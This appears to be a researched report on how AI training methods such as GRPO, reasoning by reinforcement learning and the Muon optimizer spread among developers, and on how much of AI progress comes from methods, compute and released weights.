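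On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and that scores rose with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the way it rewarded answers, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

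Even so, rivals now knew that the approach worked and had a rough idea of what to try. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a paper on the method. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam, and the newest o1 scored 79.2%. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its own training method the same day, for a model called Kimi k1.5 that scored 77.5%. This suggests that a capable developer could work out much of the approach from OpenAI's results alone.

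DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The usual method before it, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model will do on a question, and rewards the model for beating the estimate. The second network is often about as large as the model itself. GRPO replaces it with a simple comparison between several attempts at the same question:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to one question.
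2. A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if the final number is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, meaning how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The model moves on to new questions, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

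The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where r stands for the rewards and std for their standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If six of the eight are correct, the numbers become +0.58 and −1.73. Success on a hard question therefore counts for more than success on an easy one. If all eight attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing.

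A large update based on a few lucky answers could ruin the model, so GRPO limits each step. Let ρ be the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The algorithm tries to increase

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip keeps ρ within the given range. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, a token from a correct answer in the first example can earn credit until it is 1.2 times as likely as before. The expression then stays at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, and there is nothing to gain from pushing further. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference version.

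DeepSeek first applied GRPO to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without showing it any worked solutions. This raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%, but the resulting model, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, and used the result to generate new training data. After fine-tuning on the best of these answers, it ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), puts the generated data, mixed with ordinary non-reasoning examples, at about 800,000 samples. DeepSeek later reported that this training cost $294,000, on top of roughly $5.6 million for training the base model.

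DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, almost a year before R1. The method raised a small model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%, but few developers outside the company seem to have been interested in it until R1 came out. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, calls the research community "blisteringly quick" to adopt an innovation once a model has shown that it works, and uses the frequency of the term "GRPO" in new papers as a rough measure of adoption. DeepSeek did not release its training data, but the algorithm was easy to program from the published description.

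### What the replications reproduced

The first well-known replication took four days. On 24 January 2025 Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, announced TinyZero, which applied R1-Zero's approach to an arithmetic game. The model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, so a program can generate as many problems as needed and check answers instantly. Pan's group used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 base models. The smallest, with half a billion weights, just guessed, but models with 1.5 billion weights or more learned to try a combination, check it and try another. A run with a 3-billion-weight model cost less than $30. PPO worked about as well as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, so GRPO was not essential, at least at this scale.

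Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started Open-R1 at the end of January to rebuild the missing parts of DeepSeek's work in public. It began with the data. Using 512 high-end GPUs, the team had R1 write some 800,000 solutions to 400,000 mathematics problems, checked them, and in February published a set of 220,000 problems with R1's reasoning. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model fine-tuned on part of this set scored 90.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 36.7% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek's own model of that size, which had learned from R1 in the same way, scored 91.6% and 43.3%. (The AIME has only 30 problems, so the second gap amounts to two problems.)

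The cheapest result was s1, from Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025). They selected 1,000 questions, collected reasoning for them from one of Google's Gemini models, and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights for 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. That is about seven GPU-hours, or perhaps $20 at rental prices. They also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The model scored 56.7% on the AIME, compared with 26.7% for the Qwen model it started from and 44.6% for o1-preview, the early version of o1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 59.6%, well below o1-preview's 73.3%.

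Such projects recreated o1 or R1 only in a narrow sense, though people often described them as doing so for the price of a dinner. Open-R1's early models and s1 used no reinforcement learning. They imitated the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, which required someone else to have trained one first. TinyZero did use reinforcement learning, but on one game. All three projects relied on Qwen models, which had cost far more than $30 to train.

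Later studies found that the results depended heavily on the choice of Qwen. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen and Llama models of the same size identical training on TinyZero's game. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. The Qwen model already checked its work and backtracked occasionally, and reinforcement learning could strengthen these habits. Llama caught up when the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of this behaviour before reinforcement learning, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

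*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards did not work on Llama or on Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Much of the apparent gain in some replications probably came from bringing out habits that Qwen already had, as the prompt "Let's think step by step" did with older models. Yue and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by giving models many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with enough attempts. This weakens the claim that the training taught new reasoning skills, though most users want a right answer the first time.

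DeepSeek's paper also had gaps that were easy to miss. A team led by ByteDance applied plain GRPO to Qwen's 32-billion-weight base model and got 30% on the AIME, compared with the 47% that DeepSeek reported for the same base model. *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, March 2025) describes the changes that eventually raised the team's score to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. One was to discard questions on which every attempt had succeeded or every attempt had failed, since these produce no training signal. Another changed how GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, which had given long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token than short ones. The team published its code and data, so the next group could start from there. Replicating the method at full strength, rather than just demonstrating it, had taken a specialist team about two months.

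### Muon

An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch's errors into changes to a network's weights during training. For years most developers used Adam or its variant AdamW. Another optimizer, Muon, came out of a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan ran on the code-sharing site GitHub. The goal was to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The first time, in May 2024, was 45 minutes. Tuning the existing method brought this down to 31.4 minutes, and on 4 October Muon cut it to 24.9. Every record came with its code and a log of the run.

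A network stores most of its weights in matrices, or grids of numbers. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing errors back to the weights, gives a gradient for each matrix, which is another grid showing how the loss (the model's error) responds to each weight. Adam rescales every number in the gradient separately. Muon treats the grid as a whole. It first averages recent gradients into a matrix M, which one can always write as

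M = U Σ Vᵀ

Here U and V contain directions, and Σ contains the strength of the change along each pair of directions. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 and changes the weights by

W ← W − η U Vᵀ

where η is the step size. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and this gradient:

M = [5.05, 4.95; 4.95, 5.05]

(The semicolon separates the rows.) It has a strength of 10 for the pattern in which both inputs rise together, and only 0.1 for the pattern in which one rises as the other falls. All four numbers are positive and similar, so Adam would turn each into roughly 1 on its first step. That moves the weights a lot for the first pattern and not at all for the second. Muon gives [1, 0; 0, 1], which has a strength of exactly 1 for both. The rationale is that weak patterns may contain useful information that large, repetitive ones would otherwise drown out.

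Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon instead applies a short formula five times. The formula uses only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly, and brings the strengths to between roughly 0.7 and 1.2. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) points out that this changes the geometry of the update as well as its size, so researchers can't use what they know about ordinary gradient descent to predict how Muon behaves with large steps.

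Jordan published the Muon optimizer in a blog post in December 2024, without a conference paper. Moonshot AI tested it at scale in February 2025 and found that it needed two changes for large models: weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing too large, and a correction to the step sizes for matrices of different shapes. Moonshot estimated that, with these changes, Muon needed about 52% of the compute that AdamW needed to reach the same loss. It also released Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights that uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, along with intermediate versions. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonlight was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens.

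Five months later Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights that it had trained with Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens. A new problem appeared at that scale, as some attention scores grew out of control. Moonshot added a step that shrinks the weights responsible whenever a score passes a limit, and reported no spikes in the loss during the whole run. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, used Muon for GLM-4.5 the same month. In September 2026, *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* described the optimizer as "increasingly used" for pre-training.

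Moonshot's efficiency figure of nearly 2 should be treated with some caution because it comes from the company's own comparison. When Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW as carefully as its competitors in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), the best optimizers of Muon's type were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Muon also requires extra calculation, which a theoretical estimate puts at 0.5% for a run the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B. *Dion* (2025) objects that this estimate assumes no duplicated work, whereas different chips repeat some calculations in Moonshot's implementation. Kimi K2 shows that Muon works at the largest scale, but one successful run can't show how much worse AdamW would have done.

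### Why some methods took days and others years

The table lists the intervals. The dates of first adoption are approximate, since companies don't announce everything they try.

| Method | First convincing result | What others received | Time until others used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | October 2012 | Paper, part of the code | About a year to most contest entries |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Paper, full training code a week later | 12 months to GPT, 16 to BERT |
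| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | September 2024 (o1) | Results only | 4 months to R1 and Kimi k1.5 |
| The same, with R1's recipe | January 2025 | Paper and weights | 4 days to TinyZero, 2 months to DAPO |
| Muon | October 2024 | Code and logs | 4 months to Moonlight, 9 to Kimi K2 |

The cost of a first trial explains much of the difference. Pan's group could test R1's idea for less than $30 because the models were free to download and a program could check the answers. Anyone who wanted to try Muon on a large language model had to train one from scratch. Muon offers less to people who only fine-tune. According to *MuonAll*, Moonshot found that it only matched AdamW when fine-tuning a public model that another developer had pre-trained. So Muon spread among companies with large clusters, as their training schedules allowed.

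How fast a method spreads also depends on how much else developers have to change to use it. Muon replaces only one component of a training program. AlexNet required vision researchers to give up methods many had built their careers on and to learn to program GPUs. By 2025 nearly every laboratory used transformers, the same few software libraries and often the same open-weight models. This probably makes new methods faster to copy now than in 2012, though four cases from different fields can't prove such a trend.

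OpenAI's rivals took about four months to match o1 without a published recipe. Secrecy delayed them by less than that, since some of the time would have gone into training and testing even with a recipe. The recipe made a bigger difference to people with fewer resources. Everything TinyZero used was available in September 2024, but there is no sign that a university group could have produced it then. The group lacked evidence that such a simple reward would be enough.

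The most consistent pattern in the four histories is that a method can be public for a long time with little effect until someone uses it to get a result that others can't ignore. This took more than 20 years for convolutional networks and 11 months for GRPO. Muon's central step closely resembles spectral descent, which Carlson and colleagues published in 2015. The spread of a method therefore takes years if measured from the first paper, but weeks or months if measured from the first striking result. The second measure is usually more useful to forecasters, but they can't start using it until that result appears.

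### Most published methods don't spread

AlexNet, the transformer, R1 and Muon are famous because they worked. How fast they spread is a poor guide to what happens to a typical published method, which few developers ever try in a large model.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021), from a team at Google, compared dozens of published improvements to the transformer in the same program and under equal conditions. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly small changes or had been developed in that same program. The original papers may still have been honest, because an improvement may depend on details of the software or on the settings its inventors chose.

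Optimizers have a similar record. Before Muon, researchers had proposed well over a hundred, and many papers reported a clear improvement over Adam. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig compared 15 popular optimizers in *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2021), using more than 50,000 training runs. They found that none was best on every task and that Adam remained a strong choice. A common reason for inflated claims is that inventors tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with. Jordan's contest made such claims harder to sustain, because competitors had an incentive to improve the old method too, and anyone could rerun a record to check it.

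An outsider looking for early signs of a capability jump will therefore face many false alarms. In October 2024, Muon was one more optimizer with a good result on a very small model, and ignoring it would have been reasonable. Moonlight was much better evidence, because a separate team had made Muon work on a model about a hundred times larger. But anyone who waited for that evidence had less than five months' warning before Kimi K2.

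## How much of AI progress comes from shared methods rather than computing power or trade secrets?

Kimi K2 depended on a public optimizer that anyone could copy and on a training run that few companies could afford. How much warning others can expect depends on how much methods, computing power and trade secrets each usually contribute to progress. A published idea that needs little computing power could cause a capability jump almost anywhere, with little notice. A gain that needs a vast training run can come only from the few developers with enough chips, and their data centres are hard to hide. Trade secrets fit neither pattern, because few developers have them but outsiders can't see them coming.

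The answer also matters for oversight, since some proposed rules would cover only training runs above a certain amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that better methods could eventually let people train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers estimate it from how much less compute newer models need to match older ones. The simplest way is to pick a score, find the models that reached it, and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it fell. But there are often only a handful of such models, and the results can be absurd, such as a 30,000-fold improvement in a year.

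Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 instead. They measured each model's loss (its error) on standard collections of text. In simplified form, the formula is

loss = A / (N × gᵗ)^α + B / (D × hᵗ)^β

N is the number of weights, D the amount of training text, and t the time in years. The other values are estimated by fitting the equation to data. The equation treats better methods as if they multiplied N by g and D by h each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of g × h a year.

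By this estimate, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which means it fell by half every 8.4 months. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95% interval for the halving time that runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to compute and warned that no models in their data showed a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold.

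This is still the usual historical baseline, though later estimates are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the benchmark-combining method behind the ECI gave about 6 times a year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4. Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 study and the benchmark paper, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and found error bars stretching from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, was about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

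The baseline could be much too high, because the 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much to scale up partly based on how good their methods are. If the best developers train on less data because they can win without more, extra data will look less useful than it is, and the fit will attribute too much progress to the passing of time. If the best developers also use the most data, the fit will attribute too little progress to time.

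The 2024 fit gave an exponent for data of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. Taken at face value, this difference would mean the study overstated the rate of progress ninefold and the true halving time is over six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and accepts that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets.

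### Why most innovations gave small gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Cosine learning-rate schedule (how the step size changes during training) | Under 1.05 |
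| SwiGLU, a formula inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.44 |
| AdamW, compared with plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer rather than after | 1.87 |

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for four of the newer components gave a combined gain of a factor of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. An old part may do worse in a modern network than in the one it was designed for, so swapping parts one by one may exaggerate the value of the newer ones. Some innovations also help mainly in ways this test can't measure, such as keeping a large training run from breaking down or performing the same operations in less time.

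Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, even with generous allowances for innovations they did not test. They traced most of the remaining gain to two changes whose benefits grow with training compute.

The larger was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading recurrent design before it. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because text is never fully predictable. The rest fell with training compute C as follows:

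transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Ten times as much compute removes 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives a ratio of 77.

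The second change concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. An influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI favoured larger models. A developer following it with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Following the older advice wasted little compute at the scales tested in the 2020 study, but the waste grew as developers moved to larger scales.

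Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, the transformer gave a 352-fold gain, the rebalancing 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. These multiply to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. The earlier study's total of 22,000 is 6.5 times larger, and better data or untested innovations may explain the difference.

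### How a small experiment can miss a large gain

Suppose method A halves the compute a model needs at any scale. Method B saves only about 10% in a small experiment, but its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in training compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew in roughly this way. The table shows the compute-equivalent gain from each method.

| Training compute (operations) | Method A | Method B |
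|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2 | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 4.4 |
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 18 |
| 10²² | 2 | 70 |

A research group that could afford only the first row would adopt A and probably forget about B. A company that could afford the last row would find B worth 35 times as much as A. This would require no new ideas, so an outsider watching for them could miss it.

Scale dependence also makes the speed of algorithmic progress hard to define. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at a factor of 2. A fast historical trend may therefore partly reflect the growing benefit of one old idea as computing budgets rise.

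The exact figures are uncertain because they require extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude, from these experiments to the frontier of 2023. The largest models tested had 29 million weights, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. In either case, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain, so that conclusion is considerably more reliable than the total.

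*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because developers were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that work better at a fixed size, so past progress may not show what would happen then.

### What separates 809 models

Gundlach and colleagues studied what methods can do in a controlled setting. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at what separates real models from one another. They collected 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this regression:

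ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, enough to take a model from 30% to 49%. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer term captures what one company's models have in common, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder belongs to the individual model. Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 converts it into compute. The last period's effect was 0.69, so shared progress over roughly a year and a half was worth

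10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5 times as much compute

At the frontier, compute mattered far more. The best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% with an estimated 5,000 times the compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90%. Between the two models, the log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. Compute added 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and company secrets 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency compared with OpenAI's other models subtracted 1.3.

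OpenAI never published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the figure here is an outsider's estimate. If models with such estimates are excluded, the best late model is DeepSeek-V3, which used only about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Compute is still the largest contributor in that version of the analysis, at 1.5 compared with 0.7 for shared methods, though the printed contributions don't add up to the printed total.

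Methods can also make a large difference between models near the frontier. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, note that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, while a comparable or slightly weaker Llama model took 30.8 million on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but the true number would have to be 11 times higher to match Llama's.

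The 80–90% can also include progress that depended on shared ideas. By late 2022 nearly every developer used transformers, so the regression can't measure the transformer's contribution. And if a method helps large models more than small ones, the regression will count part of its benefit as an effect of compute. The result is therefore compatible with Gundlach's, since more compute improved models so much partly because developers already shared a method that could make use of it.

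Methods mattered much more below the frontier. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% on MMLU-Pro (after a correction for guessing) used about 10²³ operations. By the end of the period, a model from Nvidia reached that score with 50 times fewer operations. If small developers are included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. Shared progress and company secrets contributed about equally to the 50-fold drop.

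Companies also differed widely in how efficiently their models used compute. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient. But two models from the same company could easily differ by a factor of 40, so you can't reliably predict a model's efficiency from the company that made it.

Some of what is called "secret sauce" may be fairly ordinary. A company can gain a lot by choosing training data that resembles the test. It can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but this was possible only because BERT had already been trained.

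According to Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms may have made training at 10¹⁶ operations only about 20 times as efficient over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. The rapid gains that Mertens and colleagues found in small models are probably due more to data and to larger models that could serve as teachers than to better algorithms. Someone with a small cluster can benefit from both, but will usually be following developers at the frontier.

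### Who can originate a jump

A method that takes a lot of compute to use at the frontier may not take much to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware.

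About half of the innovations needed no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half could also have been developed on eight H100s, a type of high-end GPU. The transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight older chips. Nine innovations needed almost no operations because they produce the same results as an existing method more efficiently, which can be checked without a full training run. Several of these nine needed a large cluster for a short time, in one case with the capacity of about 480 H100s.

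The median compute used to develop an innovation has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If this continues, it will reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028, which is too much for nearly any university. But the compute for the largest training runs has grown even faster, about fivefold a year according to Bengio and colleagues. So developing a typical method takes a shrinking fraction of the compute used in the largest training runs.

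Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations and universities produced 7, but outsiders may deserve more credit than these counts suggest. For example, Barnett credits the larger base for rotary embeddings to a Meta paper from September 2023, whose experiments used a total of 10²² operations. The Reddit user bloc97 had published much the same change that summer without training anything.

The estimates are also too low because they leave out failed attempts and later tests at scale. An estimate for Muon made the same way would include a few short runs on eight GPUs but not Moonshot's work to make it usable in large models.

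A small group can therefore come up with the idea behind a capability jump, but often can't produce the jump or even find out that the idea could lead to one. When a method depends on scale, a company with a large cluster has to do both. Outsiders might then get some warning from the size of the training run, even if they overlooked the idea years earlier. But people who invent prompting methods and other post-training enhancements that need little compute can also apply them.

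### Data and reinforcement learning

That conclusion rests mainly on studies of pre-training, most of which did not separate better algorithms from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the two by training small models with combinations of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was about 1.57-fold a year, well below the usual estimates.

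Patel and Han caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can absorb more mediocre text. They add that better recipes may have helped mainly by making larger training runs possible. They also used only public data, whereas leading developers spend billions of dollars on their own data, which others can't copy from a paper.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious omission. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute the models use while answering. When they added ten of these models back, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier but became less dominant.

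GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model after GPT-4.5, shows that the exclusion can hide progress. It took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Yet GPT-5 was about a year of normal progress ahead of GPT-4.5 on the original scale of Ho and colleagues' benchmark paper. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reports in *RL environments and RL for science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months.

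Reinforcement learning also takes compute, and developers have been devoting much more to it, so these gains still depended on compute. But someone watching only for larger pre-training runs would have had no warning of them. Published papers didn't contain the full method either, because OpenAI kept it secret. DeepSeek and Moonshot still matched o1 about four months later.

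## What do released code and model weights add to a published paper?

The companies that matched o1 from its results alone had experienced engineers and large computing clusters. A university group or a hobbyist depends much more on what the developer releases besides the paper. The value of each kind of release is clearest in cases where it was missing. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private for years, and DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of molecules, without its code.

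### Where people share papers, code and models

Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free archive, before peer review or without it. Volunteer moderators screen submissions but don't check the results. Magnur and Kejriwal (2026) report in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* that AI papers often appear there months or years before the peer-reviewed version. The archive received 20,569 papers across all fields in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes part of the rise to AI tools and announces a limit on how many papers each person can submit. The archive still received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). More papers probably mean more false alarms for anyone watching for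 a capability jump.

GitHub stores programs along with the history of every change. Anyone can copy a public project and propose an improvement, called a pull request, which is how the longer context window got into llama.cpp. It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* reports 4.3 million AI projects there. In the year to September 2026, developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). By that September, AI agents were writing the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests.

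Hugging Face hosts trained models and datasets, much as GitHub hosts code. It has over 18 million users and 3 million models, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia agreed to pay $12.9 billion for the company, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the purchase has not yet closed.

Very few of the 3 million models get much use. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of downloads. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the top 200 models, while *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes the same share to 2,875 models. The two counts can't both describe the same thing, but by either count, less than 0.2% of the models get about half the downloads.

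Download counts are weak evidence of where advanced capabilities are spreading, though. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. A small model for comparing sentences, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. Many of these downloads come from automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same file.

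The number of derived models, which other people have fine-tuned or converted from an existing model, is more informative. Alibaba's Qwen family had 151,448 in August 2026, 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models combined had, and Google's models had 82,506, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba's own count for Qwen is over 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*), so the totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative.

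### GPT-3's slow spread

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, described the network and the training settings, but customers could use the model only through OpenAI's servers. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for Rethink Priorities, traces what happened next through case studies of nine models, including GPT-3.

It took 23 months for another organisation to replicate GPT-3 and share the weights. Meta did this in May 2022 with OPT-175B, which was only partly open because researchers had to apply for access. OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which Cottier counted as equal. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download.

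DeepMind needed only seven months to produce a better model, Gopher, which it kept private. Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, and that GPT-3's results gave them the main thing they lacked, which was evidence that such a large model would be so useful.

For everyone else, the main obstacle was compute. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. With experiments and failed attempts included, the estimates rise to $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. Much of the drop between the two models came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient.

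Engineering skill was the next obstacle, though more money could partly make up for less skill. A developer with about $10 million for compute could afford some mistakes and might manage with four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. With $2 million, nearly everything had to work the first time, and Cottier thought only the top three to seven laboratories could have done it.

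According to Cottier, a model or method can spread when its developer publishes it, or when others replicate it, modify it slightly in their own research, or discover it independently. Until OPT-175B was released, most organisations with a model of this kind had built their own by modifying a published design. Afterwards, more had one because they had downloaded it. Independent discovery seems to have played little part. Cottier guesses that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken about six months longer (range 1 to 18 months) to discover either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling trends behind them.

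Smaller releases also helped, in what Cottier calls a "diffusion cascade". The research group EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 and only reached a model with 20 billion weights, but Meta used part of EleutherAI's public dataset to train OPT-175B. The table gives Cottier's estimates of what various releases save a team replicating GPT-3, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. The last row gives the cost of the OPT-175B project, not a saving.

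| Release | What it saves |
|---|---|
| Training settings | 8% of the compute (1–20%) |
| Training code | 2 months for EleutherAI (1–6), 2 weeks for Meta (1–6) |
| Data, with the code to process it | 4 weeks for EleutherAI (1–10) |
| Weights | All the training compute, about $6 million |

These are one researcher's best guesses, and most of them rest on a single project. But the last row differs from the others by far more than the uncertainty in the estimates. The weights also made the model cheaper to use. Generating 150 million words cost about $240 in rented computing with BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI.

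### The forecast that publication would become more closed

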